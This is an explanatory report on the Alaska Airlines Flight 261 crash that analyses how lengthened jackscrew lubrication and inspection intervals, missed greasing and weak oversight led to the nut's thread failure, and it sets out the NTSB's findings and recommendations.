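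The FAA official who chaired the MD-80's Maintenance Review Board testified that reliability data from the airlines and the manufacturer supported the new recommendation. But his board had lengthened the C check as a package, without analysing each job in it. The NTSB found that the process took no account of the earlier recommendation of 600 to 900 hours. Although the manufacturer's name was on the document, nobody consulted its design engineers, who understood the part best. They did not know that the interval had changed.

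The reliability data may also have been less relevant than they seemed. If the 1991 survey is a guide, many of the aircraft in the data had been greased about every 800 hours. Their good record was evidence that an 800-hour interval worked, but it was little evidence that an interval more than four times as long would work.

### What changed when Alaska counted months

By July 1988, Alaska had switched the C check, and with it the end-play check, from flight hours to months. At that time, 26 months of flying came to about 6,400 hours, within the recommended 7,000. But the airline later flew its MD-80s more. The month-to-hour conversions imply that each aircraft flew about 246 hours a month in 1988 and 318 in 1996, or roughly eight hours a day in 1988 and ten and a half in 1996.

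At the 1996 flying rate, 26 months came to about 8,280 hours. The end-play interval had therefore passed the recommended limit before Alaska extended it, without anyone changing the programme or asking the FAA. The extension to 30 months added another 1,270 hours. On these figures, about 60 per cent of the interval's growth since 1988 came from extra flying and 40 per cent from the FAA-approved extension.

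The aircraft that later crashed flew 6,520 hours between its end-play checks of May 1993 and May 1995, and 8,505 hours before the next check, in September 1997.

The manufacturer had set limits in both hours and months and told airlines to observe whichever came first. Alaska adopted the 30-month limit and left out the hours. The NTSB found that it was the only US airline with no hour limit on either lubrication or inspection. The Board accepted that a calendar limit can suit tasks that deal with corrosion or ageing, which depend on time, but the threads of a jackscrew nut wear as the aircraft flies.

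If the hour limit had been in place, Alaska would have had to check the aircraft's end play at least 1,800 hours before the crash. The Board found that the longer interval, and the FAA's approval of it, allowed the threads to wear until they failed, with no opportunity to detect the wear.

### One missed lubrication

Longer lubrication intervals make a missed job more serious. At the 1996 rate of flying, an MD-80 flew about 3,820 hours a year:

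| | 700-hour interval | 2,550-hour interval |
|---|---|---|
| Lubrications per year | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| Longest gap if mechanics miss none | 700 hours | 2,550 hours |
| Longest gap if they miss one | 1,400 hours (about 4 months) | 5,100 hours (16 months) |
| Longest gap if they miss two in a row | 2,100 hours | 7,650 hours |

If mechanics missed six lubrications in a row at the shorter interval, the gap between lubrications would still be shorter than if they missed one at the longer interval.

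A gap between lubrications causes damage only if the grease stops working before the next one. The NTSB inferred that a proper lubrication lasted the full eight months, because otherwise Alaska's other MD-80s would also have shown excessive wear. The extended interval could therefore work if mechanics did the job properly every time, but it left little or no proven margin for error.

If mechanics missed or botched one lubrication in ten, at random, and grease lasted exactly 2,550 hours, a jackscrew due for lubrication every 700 hours would run short of grease only after three failures in a row. In a fleet of 40 aircraft, that would happen about once every five years. With a 2,550-hour interval, a single failure would be enough, and the fleet would have five or six such cases a year. The failure rate is invented, and real mistakes are not random. A mechanic who has misunderstood the job will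 probably get it wrong every time, and in that case a shorter interval helps only if someone else does the next lubrication.

The end-play check was supposed to catch the results of such mistakes, but Alaska was also lengthening the interval between checks. Under the 1985 schedule, a nut that began wearing quickly just after a check would have been measured again within 5,000 hours. By 1996, it could go nearly twice as long between measurements.

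### What other airlines did

The NTSB surveyed all 13 US airlines that had at least ten DC-9s, MD-80s or their successors, the MD-90 and the 717. For the MD-80, lubrication intervals ranged from 600 hours to Alaska's 2,550. End-play check intervals ranged from 7,000 to 10,500 hours. Alaska's was the second longest, although the longest had an hour limit.

Alaska's lubrication interval looks less unusual next to those of airlines flying related aircraft. One airline greased its DC-9s only every 2,530 hours, and every operator of MD-90s and 717s used the full 3,600-hour interval.

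Three weeks after the crash, The Seattle Times' *Many airlines lubricated jackscrews more often than Alaska* reported some airlines' lubrication intervals along with the results of emergency inspections the FAA had ordered. The inspections had found reportable problems, from grit in the grease to excessive wear, on 22 aircraft nationwide.

| Airline | Lubrication interval | Aircraft with reportable problems |
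|---|---|---|
| Airborne Express | 500 hours | 0 of 73 |
| American | 900 hours | 0 |
| Hawaiian | 1,000 hours | 3 of 15 |
| US Airways | 2,500 hours | 0 of 62 |
| Alaska | 2,500 hours | 6 of 34 |

US Airways is the best evidence in Alaska's favour, because it used the same interval on nearly twice as many aircraft and reported no problems. Hawaiian's results are weaker evidence. It greased far more often than Alaska and still had problems with three aircraft, but the NTSB later examined two assemblies from one Hawaiian DC-9 and blamed their rapid wear on grit-blasting material in the grease, which more frequent lubrication might not have prevented.

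So a long interval did not wear out jackscrews by itself. This is compatible with the NTSB's finding that the extensions made a missed or inadequate lubrication more likely to lead to excessive wear. US Airways may have lubricated its jackscrews more reliably, or it may have been lucky.

The intervals varied so much because the FAA agreed them with each airline separately. There are reasons to do this, since aircraft differ in age, in the climate they fly in and in how many landings they make, and some maintenance departments have more experience than others. But Doug Hurlihy, a former NTSB investigator, told The Seattle Times that an interval was "whatever the inspector and the airline agree makes sense". Michael Barr, who directed aviation safety programmes at the University of Southern California, thought every airline should meet the same standard.

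### Did Alaska do it to save money?

Alaska told The Seattle Times in a written statement that the longer lubrication interval resulted from "demonstrated reliability". The newspaper added that large airlines tended to push harder for longer intervals because even minor changes can save a lot of money across a big fleet, but it did not cite any decision at Alaska.

Lubricating the jackscrew less often saved very little money. Boeing, which had taken over McDonnell Douglas in 1997, estimated that a proper lubrication took about 4.5 hours of labour. Going from 5.5 lubrications a year to 1.5 therefore saved 18 hours per aircraft, or 720 hours a year in a fleet of 40. Even at $83 an hour, the highest in-house rate that the DOT Inspector General later reported, the saving was about $60,000 a year.

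Lengthening the C-check interval was worth much more. If Alaska had kept the 2,500-hour interval of 1985, 40 aircraft flying 3,820 hours a year would have needed about 61 C checks annually. At 15 months they needed 32, so the airline avoided about 29 heavy checks a year. An airline in Alaska's position had a strong financial reason to lengthen the C-check interval and hardly any to neglect the jackscrew, but the end-play check was scheduled with the C check, so its interval grew too.

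That argument is about incentives and does not prove a motive. None of the NTSB's 46 findings mentions cost. The closest its report comes is a separate statement by Board member John Goglia, who wrote that Alaska had expanded rapidly "with the goal of becoming more profitable". He thought that as the airline grew busier, the pressure to keep aircraft on schedule put increasing stress on its maintenance facilities. He also said that neither the lubrication nor the inspection extension had a sound technical basis. The other three members concurred with his statement, but it is not a formal finding and does not say that Alaska extended either interval to save money.

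In November 1999 the supervisor of the FAA office responsible for Alaska wrote that the airline was in "a state of aggressive growth and expansion", but the last extension had come three years earlier. The increase in daily flying between 1988 and 1996 is better evidence because it coincided with the extensions. More flying makes each day in the hangar more expensive, which gave Alaska a growing reason to space out its checks. It also wears parts out in fewer months, so the jackscrews needed checks more often.

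### The change of grease

Alaska also changed the grease it used on the jackscrew. The maintenance manual called for grease that met a particular military specification, and the airline used Mobilgrease 28. In January 1996 it asked McDonnell Douglas whether it could use Aeroshell 33, a newer product that met a different specification, because it flew both Boeing 737s and MD-80s and wanted to use fewer types of grease. This is the only change to Alaska's jackscrew maintenance for which the record contains a plain business reason, although that reason was simplicity and the NTSB did not estimate any savings.

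McDonnell Douglas replied that it would have to test the grease in a laboratory first. The tests had begun by January 1997 and could take a year, but the company never finished them. In September 1997, it told Alaska that it had "no technical objection" as long as the airline kept the grease away from very hot areas such as wheel bearings. It warned that early results suggested water washed Aeroshell 33 away somewhat more easily, so parts exposed to the weather might need greasing more or less often than before. It also said that it could not yet vouch for the grease's performance, and that Alaska would have to watch for adverse effects and obtain any FAA approval it needed.

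Alaska had started the paperwork in July, two months before it received this answer. Its internal change form lacked several required signatures, and there was no sign that the reliability programme's control board had approved the change, as the airline's rules required. Alaska nevertheless revised the jackscrew's task cards, along with 34 other cards, in December 1997 and January 1998. Two successive directors of engineering could not explain to the NTSB how the change had gone through.

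The FAA learned of the new grease from a routine monthly list of revised task cards. Alaska did not justify the change and did not have to, because it needed only FAA acceptance. The principal maintenance inspector later said of the change, "I don't know that anybody caught that or noticed it".

After the crash, the FAA asked Alaska for the evidence supporting its switch from Mobilgrease to Aeroshell 33. The airline sent a trade magazine article, extracts from manuals, letters and the specifications of the two greases, but nothing about how Aeroshell 33 performed on an MD-80. In April 2000 the FAA disapproved the change, and Alaska went back to Mobilgrease.

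The NTSB ruled out the change of grease as a factor in the accident. In more than 50 wear tests it commissioned, metal samples wore more slowly with the new grease, Aeroshell 33, than with the old one, Mobilgrease 28. Contamination, ageing and cold made little difference. Mixtures of the two greases failed an industry standard for compatibility at some ratios, but not by enough to affect lubrication. Only samples without grease wore much faster, up to ten times as fast.

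It still criticised Alaska's approach. The airline had extended the lubrication interval based on its experience with one grease, then switched to another about 17 months later. It did not specifically track how the new grease performed, although the manufacturer had warned that it might affect how often the jackscrew needed lubricating. Alaska could have checked this by measuring the end play on a few aircraft.

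### What the NTSB asked for

Within two weeks of the crash, the FAA issued an airworthiness directive, which airlines must obey. This order and a second one in July 2000 required operators of the MD-80 and its relatives to lubricate the jackscrew every 650 hours and check its end play every 2,000. This put the lubrication interval back within the range that Alaska had exceeded in 1988. The NTSB thought even 2,000 hours might be too long between end-play checks, because some nuts had worn much faster than expected. It asked for an interval that would give mechanics at least two chances to find a badly worn nut in time.

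The directives covered only one part, and Alaska soon found a similar problem elsewhere on the tail. In July 2002 it reported extreme wear in bearings that support the MD-80's rudder trim tab, a small control surface. One bearing fell apart when mechanics removed it. Alaska had been greasing these bearings at every C check, or about every 4,350 hours. It cut the interval to 1,200 hours, the lower end of the manufacturer's older recommendation.

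In February 2002, an FAA-led study reported that the industry had no process to ensure that airlines evaluated manufacturers' safety-related maintenance recommendations or consulted manufacturers before changing safety-related procedures.

The NTSB addressed grease in October 2001, before it addressed lubrication intervals. It recommended that an airline wishing to change how it lubricated a critical system first give the FAA technical data showing that the change was safe. The airline would then need approval from its principal maintenance inspector and the agreement of the FAA office that certifies aircraft designs. The Board closed the recommendation in July 2002 and classified the FAA's action as acceptable.

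The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2003), a letter sent to the FAA's administrator that January, extended the idea to maintenance intervals. Three of its 16 recommendations concerned them:

- The FAA should review existing intervals for tasks that could affect critical components, identify those that airlines or manufacturers had lengthened without adequate engineering justification, and require changes.
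- It should examine how manufacturers recommend intervals and how airlines revise them, publish a report and correct the process.
- It should require airlines to submit data for each task before changing such an interval, and to obtain written approval from the principal maintenance inspector and written agreement from the certification office.

The first two recommendations both called for intervals that took account of the original designers' assumptions, rested on adequate data, and left a margin for jobs that mechanics missed or did badly. Alaska's 1996 lubrication interval would have had trouble meeting any of these tests, because it rested on an MSG-3 figure that nobody had checked with the designers and left the airline's mechanics almost no room for a mistake.

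The third recommendation would have changed the most for airlines. Alaska could extend a whole check interval by up to 10 per cent on its own authority, and could obtain a larger extension with data from five aircraft. Under the Board's proposal, it would have had to justify the end-play check separately, to an engineer as well as an inspector. Because each C check contains many jobs, longer intervals would have been slower and more expensive to obtain, though the rule would have applied only to jobs that could affect critical components.

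## How the jackscrew of Flight 261 wore out between inspections

An MD-83's horizontal stabiliser is a small wing, about 40 feet from tip to tip, on top of the tail fin. Two hinges support it at the back, and the jackscrew assembly supports it at the front. Raising the front edge tips the aircraft's nose down, and lowering it tips the nose up. Pilots make larger changes of pitch with the elevators, movable panels on the stabiliser's rear edge. For fine adjustment, or trim, pilots move the whole stabiliser so that they do not have to keep pulling or pushing on the controls.

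### A steel screw in a bronze nut

The screw is a steel shaft about two feet long. Its upper end carries the front of the stabiliser, and its lower end runs through a nut mounted in the fin. An electric motor turns the screw, which moves up or down through the nut, moving the stabiliser with it. Switches stop the motor when the stabiliser reaches 2.1 degrees nose-down. If the switches fail, a steel stop near the bottom of the screw catches on the nut at about 3.1 degrees.

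In normal flight the stabiliser pulls on the screw with a force of 1,600 to 7,500 pounds, according to Boeing's *Submission to the National Transportation Safety Board* (2002). This presses the threads of the screw and nut together, and they rub whenever the screw turns. Douglas made the nut of aluminium bronze, which is softer than the steel screw, so that nearly all the wear would occur in the nut. It expected a properly greased nut's threads to lose 0.001 inch every 1,000 flight hours, slowly enough to last the aircraft's planned life of 30,000 hours.

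The nut had a large reserve of strength. Its threads make 32 turns, each about 0.15 inch thick at the base. A Boeing structures manager testified that a new nut was more than 15 times as strong as the design loads required. A nut worn to the end-play limit of 0.040 inch was still ten times as strong as necessary, and one worn to twice that limit was five times as strong as necessary.

Douglas also provided backups. The screw and the titanium tube inside it could each carry the load if the other broke. The nut had two separate threads wound side by side, in case one failed. But none of these backups would work if the nut lost both threads. The two threads rubbed against the same screw and shared the same grease, so they wore out together, and the FAA later acknowledged that having two gave no redundancy against wear. The DC-9 and MD-80 had only one jackscrew, whereas the DC-8, an earlier Douglas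 airliner with a similar system, had two.

### Why certification accepted the design

Douglas's 1965 fault analysis for the DC-9 did not account for the loss of all the nut's threads, and the company did not at first recommend regular checks for wear. Airlines soon found nuts wearing too fast. Six early assemblies had worn at 0.0056 to 0.0073 inch per 1,000 hours, roughly six times the expected rate. Douglas hardened the screws, introduced the end-play check and set the 0.040-inch limit. By 1991 wear averaged 0.0011 inch per 1,000 hours on DC-9s and 0.0013 on MD-80s.

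When the FAA certified the MD-80 in 1980, it did not require the trim system to meet newer rules, because the design had changed little. Under the newer rule for aircraft systems, a failure that prevents a safe landing must be extremely improbable, which FAA guidance defines as a chance of about one in a billion per flight hour. Under the same guidance, designers should assume that any single part can fail, however unlikely the failure.

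An FAA certification engineer testified at the NTSB's hearing that this rule would not have caught the problem. He classed the nut as structure, not as a system, and structural rules required it to bear its loads without cracking, which it did easily. Neither structural nor systems analysis treated wear as a way for a part to fail, and he said the data needed to calculate that risk did not exist. He also said the jackscrew assembly was not a "principal structural element", which he defined as a part whose undetected failure could lead to the loss of the aircraft, although the nut on Flight 261 fits that definition.

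The design therefore relied on maintenance. Grease was meant to keep the wear slow, and measurements were meant to catch any nut that wore too fast. In 1984 McDonnell Douglas had warned airlines about three assemblies that had worn out in less than 6,000 hours. Two of them had dry grease passages, and the company thought inadequate lubrication was the most probable cause. The end-play check had caught the worn nuts in time.

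### The heavy check of September 1997

The aircraft that became Flight 261 was five years old and had flown 17,699 hours when it entered Alaska's Oakland hangar for a C check on 26 September 1997. The airline planned to release it late on 30 September.

On 27 September a mechanic and an inspector measured the end play and wrote that it was at the maximum allowable limit, 0.040 inch. The inspector and the day shift's lead mechanic, who later reported the airline to the FAA, planned to replace the nut, but Alaska did not keep jackscrew assemblies in stock. Shift notes from the next two days show that staff looked for an engineering order and tried to get parts. The night shift's entry for 29 September included "continue parts ordering (PANIC)" and a warning that Tuesday's departure looked doubtful. The engineering order was for a different aircraft model, and Alaska later found no record that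 anyone had ordered a jackscrew.

The evening shift then asked for a repeat check. On 30 September the night shift's lead mechanic crossed out the planned replacement. A different mechanic and inspector measured the end play five times and recorded 0.033 inch each time. The aircraft left at 3 a.m. on 2 October with the same jackscrew.

The notes show time pressure, but the lead mechanic who cancelled the replacement gave another reason. He said a reading of 0.040 was within the limit, so nobody should have written it up as a defect. He was right about the limit, which required replacement only above 0.040. The first inspector agreed that the reading was not excessive but called it "right on the edge", with two years to go before the next check. The FBI investigated the episode and found no illegal activity, according to The Seattle Times' *NTSB rejects Alaska theory on crash of Flight 261*.

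The inspector's concern was justified for either reading. At the average MD-80 wear rate, the 9,550 hours Alaska then allowed between checks would add about 0.012 inch of wear. A nut at 0.033 inch would reach 0.045 by the next check, and one at 0.040 would reach 0.052. Under the 5,000-hour interval of 1985, a nut at 0.033 would have ended just under the limit. Alaska had lengthened the interval without lowering the wear reading at which it replaced the nut.

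The first mechanic said he had never seen so much wear on an Alaska MD-80, including some that were three times as old as this one. Airlines did not have to record readings within the limit, so nobody could easily check how fast this nut had been wearing.

### How reliable the measurement was

Before an end-play check, the stabiliser's weight holds the screw's threads against one side of the nut's threads. A mechanic tightens a tool called a restraining fixture to pull the stabiliser the other way. The screw shifts by the width of the gap between the threads, and a dial gauge measures the movement.

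Investigators made deliberate mistakes in this procedure and found that readings could be off by up to 0.005 inch either way. Most of the error came from the screw turning slightly during the test. When they stopped it from turning, the error fell to 0.0015 inch. Two readings of the same nut could therefore differ by more than the 0.007 inch that separated the Oakland measurements. The five matching readings don't rule out an error, since repeating a test with the same set-up can repeat its error.

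The restraining fixture was another possible source of error. The NTSB found that Alaska had only one, which it had made itself, though the airline maintained that the manufacturer had supplied it. The original was no longer fit to test. None of Alaska's other home-made fixtures matched the manufacturer's drawings, and in several tests they gave readings up to about 0.005 inch lower than a Boeing fixture did. If the original had the same fault, the nut may have been over the limit in September 1997. In August 2000 Alaska grounded 18 MD-80s because of doubts about these tools, but new checks with Boeing fixtures found all of them within limits.

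The NTSB analyzed later readings statistically and rated the reliability of the on-aircraft check as very low. Boeing replied that the check gave consistent results when mechanics did it properly. Both claims can be true, but airlines have to rely on the check as mechanics actually do it. Still, errors of a few thousandths of an inch matter only when a nut is near the limit, and they could not have hidden the wear that followed.

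### Lubrication on paper

Records show that Alaska mechanics lubricated the jackscrew during the September 1997 check, on 26 June 1998, during the next C check in January 1999, and for the last time on 24 September 1999 in San Francisco. Two of the intervals slightly exceeded the airline's eight-month limit, but not by enough to explain the wear on the nut.

The plane crashed about four months and 1,400 flight hours after the last recorded lubrication. When investigators recovered the screw from the seabed, they found no fresh grease on the part that works inside the nut, only small flakes of dried grease stuck to torn strips of thread. The inside of the nut had none. Seawater and rinsing might have removed some, but grease remained at the ends of the screw and on the outside of the nut.

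Mechanics had to pump grease into the nut through a fitting, brush more onto the screw, and then run the screw through its full travel to spread the grease. On Flight 261, hard, dry residue blocked the passage behind the nut's fitting, with softer red grease trapped on the other side. The red grease looked like Mobilgrease 28, although Alaska's task cards had specified Aeroshell 33 since the winter of 1997–98. Either someone had used the old grease after the change, or nobody had pumped new grease into the fitting since.

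In a test with a transparent nut, applying grease through the passage alone or by brush alone coated all the working threads. The blocked passage therefore does not fully explain the dry threads, and the brushing must also have failed or not happened.

The mechanic responsible for the September 1999 lubrication described doing such jobs outdoors, usually in the evening and sometimes in the rain, wearing a headlamp and standing in the basket of a lift truck. He thought the work took about an hour, including opening the panels, while Boeing estimated 4.5 hours of labour. Boeing's manual called for pumping in grease until all the old grease came out, but the steps on Alaska's card did not include this. The mechanic answered "I don't" when asked how he knew when to stop pumping, and he could not remember looking for grease at the top of the nut.

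His account is evidence that the job was poorly understood, but it cannot explain the crash alone, because the plane flew too little after September 1999 for so much wear to develop. An official involved in the investigation told The Seattle Times that nobody would ever know why the lubrication was missing.

### How fast the nut wore

The aircraft flew 8,885 hours between the September 1997 check and the crash. Investigators later found strips of the nut's thread wrapped around the screw. The two they measured were 0.013 and 0.017 inch thick where they had torn away, so roughly 90 per cent of the original thickness had worn away. Boeing put the total wear at 0.140 inch or more.

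A new jackscrew already has 0.003 to 0.010 inch of end play, so the 1997 readings correspond to 0.023 to 0.037 inch of wear. Subtracting that from the total gives the wear after the check:

| Period | Hours flown | Thread worn away | Wear per 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery to September 1997 | 17,699 | 0.023–0.037 inch | 0.0013–0.0021 inch |
| September 1997 to the crash | 8,885 | 0.103–0.117 inch | 0.012–0.013 inch |

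For the second period, Boeing used a rounder figure of about 0.010 inch per 1,000 hours, ten times the normal rate. This matches the NTSB's wear tests on ungreased samples. If a dry nut wears at ten times the MD-80 average, this one must have run dry for at least 7,800 of its last 8,885 hours. That probably overstates the time somewhat, because badly worn threads bend and then wear faster, but several lubrications must still have failed.

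The next end-play check was due in late March 2000, about two months after the crash. The next table shows when a first check would have fallen under other intervals, and the end play if the nut wore steadily at Boeing's rounded rate:

| Interval | First check due | Flight hours before the crash | Estimated end play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 hours (required after the crash) | April 1998 | 6,885 | 0.053–0.060 inch |
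| 5,000 hours (Alaska in 1985) | February 1999 | 3,885 | 0.083–0.090 inch |
| 7,000 hours (manufacturer's recommendation) | August 1999 | 1,885 | 0.103–0.110 inch |
| 26 months (Alaska in 1988) | November 1999 | About 700 | 0.115–0.122 inch |

All these readings are well over the limit. Bent threads would have lowered the later ones somewhat, but a nut worn that badly would still have failed the check. Even at the 26-month interval that Alaska abandoned in 1996, a check would have caught the wear about two months before the crash.

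Mechanics also did a C check on the aircraft in Oakland in January 1999. By the same estimate, the end play was then at least 0.080 inch, twice the limit. They did not measure it because the end-play check was due only at every second C check, although Douglas had first recommended it at every one.

Replacing the assembly in 1997 would probably have prevented the crash too. Even if a new nut had worn at the same high rate, its threads would still have been about twice as thick as the ones that failed, and mechanics would have found the wear at the March 2000 check. The new nut would also have started with a clear grease passage.

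### The last flight

The stabiliser stopped moving as Flight 261 climbed through about 23,400 feet after leaving Puerto Vallarta. According to Boeing, the worn threads had bent into the screw and jammed it. The aircraft was still controllable, and the pilots flew it by hand for most of the next two hours. At first they had to pull on the controls with up to 50 pounds of force, and later with about ten.

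At 16:09 the pilots tried the trim system again while talking to Alaska's maintenance staff. The motor broke the jam and tore away what was left of the nut's threads. The screw slid up through the nut until its lower stop caught. This put the stabiliser beyond its normal nose-down limit, and the aircraft dived from 31,050 feet to about 24,000 before the pilots regained control.

For the next ten minutes, the stop and the titanium tube inside the screw held the front of the stabiliser. The stop pulled on one side of the tube, and in tests a tube broke at only 25,576 pounds under an off-centre pull, compared with 74,400 pounds under a straight one. The tube on Flight 261 also developed fatigue cracks. When the pilots extended the flaps and slats to prepare for landing, the load on the tail rose and the tube broke. The front of the stabiliser swung up to at least 14 degrees, far more than the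 elevators could counteract. The aircraft pitched down and rolled upside down, and it hit the sea about 80 seconds later.

The Board did not fault the pilots for heading towards California, because their checklists did not call for landing at the nearest suitable airport. It did criticise them for using the autopilot and trim motors after the jam. Doing so may have affected when the threads gave way, but they were already nearly worn away.

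### The cause, and the accounts the NTSB rejected

The NTSB (2002) gave the probable cause as a loss of pitch control after the nut's threads failed in flight. Excessive wear had caused the failure, and Alaska's insufficient lubrication had caused the wear. The Board named three contributing factors:

- Alaska's longer lubrication interval, and the FAA's approval of it, made it more likely that a missed or inadequate lubrication would lead to excessive wear.
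- Alaska's longer end-play interval, and the FAA's approval of it, allowed the wear to continue until the threads failed, with no opportunity to detect it.
- The MD-80 had no fail-safe mechanism to prevent a catastrophe if the nut lost all its threads.

Aeroshell 33, the grease that the manufacturer had not objected to, did not increase wear in the NTSB's tests. Alaska had argued for months that it might have corroded the nut, perhaps after mixing with the old grease, which would have shifted attention from missed maintenance to Boeing's advice. The theory was reasonable to test because Alaska had changed greases only a couple of years before the crash, but the stains the grease left on metal samples came from its additives, not from corrosion. The NTSB also found no connection between the grease and damage to steering parts on Alaska's Boeing 737s, which the airline had suspected. The Board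 removed one of Alaska's representatives from the investigation, concluding that his work on the grease had "delayed and frustrated" the investigation.

Boeing blamed the wear on a long period without adequate lubrication, combined with Alaska's long interval between end-play checks. It ruled out faulty materials and manufacture, excessive loads and excessive use of the trim, and the physical evidence supports those conclusions. Its account matched the NTSB's on how the nut wore out but differed on two contributing factors. Boeing thought the lubrication interval should not have mattered, because proper greasing every 3,600 hours had kept wear low on other aircraft, and it defended the design as safe.

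The first disagreement is partly about the purpose of a lubrication interval. Boeing's evidence is about jackscrews that mechanics greased properly, while the NTSB was concerned with how much protection remained when they did not. The NTSB's reasoning fits this accident better, although scheduling lubrication more often would have helped only if mechanics had done some of it effectively.

The Seattle Times' *NTSB blames Alaska, FAA in Flight 261 crash* reported that more than 40 wrongful-death suits were due for trial in April 2003. Either Alaska or Boeing could have to pay compensation. Boeing could also have to pay punitive damages, but an international treaty protected Alaska from them.

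### The dispute over a fail-safe design

Boeing argued that maintenance is a normal part of keeping any aircraft safe. Airlines also have to inspect the airframe for cracks and corrosion, and skipping those inspections can be catastrophic. The DC-9 and MD-80 had flown more than 100 million hours without another accident caused by the jackscrew assembly. That is a strong record, but one accident in 100 million hours is still ten times the rate that FAA guidance treats as extremely improbable. The nut did not have to meet that standard, and a single accident gives only a rough estimate of the rate.

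The NTSB's staff wanted the Board to recommend that the FAA require a redesign. After a "fierce debate" at their meeting in December 2002, the members chose a weaker recommendation. They asked the FAA to look for ways to prevent a catastrophe if the threads failed and to require them on existing and future aircraft "if practicable". For new designs, they recommended that the FAA refuse to certify any stabiliser trim system in which one failure could be catastrophic, whether the part counted as structure or as a system. They also asked the FAA to consider wear in certification.

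An FAA spokeswoman told The Seattle Times that the agency did not think the roughly 2,100 aircraft in service needed redesigning, though it would consider devices to show jackscrew wear. She agreed that Alaska had failed to lubricate the jackscrew properly but said the airline's intervals were well within industry norms.

Because a redesign would take time at best, the Board also asked for better maintenance of the existing jackscrews. It wanted airlines to enlarge the access panels, flush out old grease before adding new, and have an inspector sign off on every lubrication. It also wanted them to record each aircraft's end-play readings and calculate its wear rate.

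In its later account of the crash, the FAA was more critical of the design than its engineer had been at the hearing. It listed the assumption that the two threads provided enough redundancy as one of the errors behind the accident. It also cited a DC-8 whose nut had lost all its threads in 1997, and said the danger of such a failure was already known but had led to no special emphasis on maintaining the part.

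## Alaska's maintenance organisation and its FAA office

Alaska's own mechanics did the heavy checks on the Flight 261 aircraft, so contracting out cannot explain the state of its jackscrew. At the time of the crash, the airline had about 10,000 employees and 88 aircraft, 49 of them Boeing 737s and 39 from the MD-80 family. It did heavy maintenance at Oakland and Seattle, with six or seven aircraft in the process in any month. About 450 of its roughly 900 mechanics worked in shifts around the clock at the Seattle hangar, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mechanics Say Alaska Air Rushed Jets*.

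### Fewer costs, more flying

Alaska lost $85 million in 1992 and $31 million in 1993, as new rivals offered West Coast fares as low as $39. The Seattle Times' *Did Alaska Airlines' `can-do' ethic go too far?* (2000) described how the chief executive, Raymond Vecci, cut salaries, cabin crew and meals. He also hired John Fowler as vice-president of maintenance to save money in that department. John Kelly, who took over from Vecci in February 1995, kept costs down and focused on keeping aircraft flying. The average Alaska aircraft was in service for 8.2 hours a day in 1993 and 11.5 in 1998, while the industry average rose from 9.4 to 9.9. Annual profit grew from $17.3 million in 1995 to $134.2 million in 1999.

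Fowler's appointment is the best evidence that the cost cutting extended to maintenance, but the explanation for the appointment is the newspaper's own, and the article names no maintenance task that he cut. Alaska had also begun to lengthen the jackscrew's lubrication interval before the losses.

Comparisons of spending are hard to interpret. In 1999 Alaska spent $262 on maintenance for each hour its MD-80s and 737-400s were in service, compared with an industry average of $322. Alaska replied that its aircraft of these types averaged 6.9 years old, against 11.2 nationally, and that newer aircraft need less work. Heavy flying also lowered the figure, because Alaska scheduled its C checks by the calendar. An aircraft that flew more between checks cost less per hour to maintain, even if mechanics did the same work at each one.

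The Los Angeles Times ranked ten airlines by their 1998 maintenance spending per seat-mile. Alaska came seventh, spending more than Delta, Trans World Airlines and United. Dividing the same totals by the number of aircraft puts Alaska ninth, at about $930,000 each, but some of the other airlines had larger aircraft. Neither ranking shows whether Alaska spent enough.

### The empty posts

Federal rules require an airline to have full-time, qualified directors of maintenance, operations and safety. Alaska's director of maintenance post became vacant on 12 June 1998 and was still vacant when FAA inspectors visited in April 2000. Two people shared the job, but the maintenance manual did not divide the duties between them, and the inspectors found confusion about who was responsible for what. The director of operations post was also vacant. The director of safety also ran quality control and training,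 and did not report to the company's top management. The NTSB thought the lack of full-time directors of maintenance and safety showed that the airline put too little emphasis on both areas.

The maintenance post became vacant too late to explain the longer intervals or the September 1997 decision to keep the worn jackscrew. Mechanics recorded three more lubrications of that jackscrew before the crash, all while the post was vacant. The Board concluded that they must have missed at least one or done it inadequately, but it did not link this to the vacancy.

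The US Department of Defense, which every two years surveys the airlines it uses, inspected Alaska in September 1998, three months after the post fell vacant. Its team reported "minimal management turnover" in key positions and said the airline's programme for monitoring its own maintenance provided "strong oversight". Nineteen months later, the FAA found that Alaska had no functional programme of this kind. The programme may have deteriorated in between, but the FAA's team also had more reason to look for faults, because it was inspecting after a fatal crash and the Defense Department's survey was routine.

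### Pressure to return aircraft

The Defense Department's team noticed that Alaska's busy flying schedule had made it hard to finish some heavy checks on time in the summer of 1998. This evidence is useful because the team recorded it before the crash and was not in a dispute with the airline, unlike the mechanics who provided most of the other evidence.

In February 1997 Alaska sent a Seattle mechanic, John Gustafson, to Spokane to repair an MD-80 engine. He and a colleague could not get it to run properly. Gustafson said managers called him about every 20 minutes for seven hours, trying to get him to sign for the aircraft so that it could return to Seattle. He refused, and other mechanics flew in and signed. The aircraft went back without passengers. His colleague confirmed his account, but Fowler wrote that the company had found no evidence of "undue pressure or illegal paperwork requests".

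Six weeks after the crash, 64 Seattle mechanics and inspectors wrote to the airline's leaders. They said a manager had "pressured, threatened and intimidated" them into breaking federal rules and had told them to put unserviceable parts back on aircraft, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Workers’ Charge Sets Off New Alaska Air Probe* (2000). In one of the disputes behind the letter, a mechanic refused to approve a repair to a 737's rudder control unit, and the manager signed for it himself.

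The manager denied wrongdoing. His lawyer said he had not supervised heavy maintenance on the MD-80s, and that the mechanics resented his cuts to overtime and his insistence on correct procedures. Alaska put him on leave and interviewed the mechanics with FAA inspectors present. The airline concluded that no unsafe aircraft had left the hangar, though some mechanics complained that the FAA's notes left out what they had said about unairworthy aircraft. Alaska later gave the manager a new job overseeing maintenance by outside contractors.

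Bill Ayer, the airline's president, acknowledged pressure to return aircraft quickly but said that an effective maintenance programme kept it under control. He attributed the letter to poor communication and unclear procedures. A federal safety official told the Los Angeles Times that such pressure existed throughout the industry and depended largely on an airline's resources. Alaska had fewer than 90 aircraft and American had 648, so having one out of service affected Alaska more.

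The NTSB's one finding about pressure on the day of the crash was that Alaska's dispatchers appeared to have tried to influence the pilots of Flight 261 to continue to San Francisco instead of diverting to Los Angeles. The pilots chose Los Angeles. The Board asked the FAA to tell dispatch and maintenance control staff not to suggest that a crew with a malfunction keep flying for the sake of the schedule. The Board made no similar finding about pressure on staff in the hangars.

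### John Liotine and the grand jury

John Liotine, the lead mechanic at Oakland, planned to replace the worn jackscrew nut, but a later shift cancelled his plan in 1997. He learned of the cancellation only after the crash, and his complaint to the FAA was about other aircraft.

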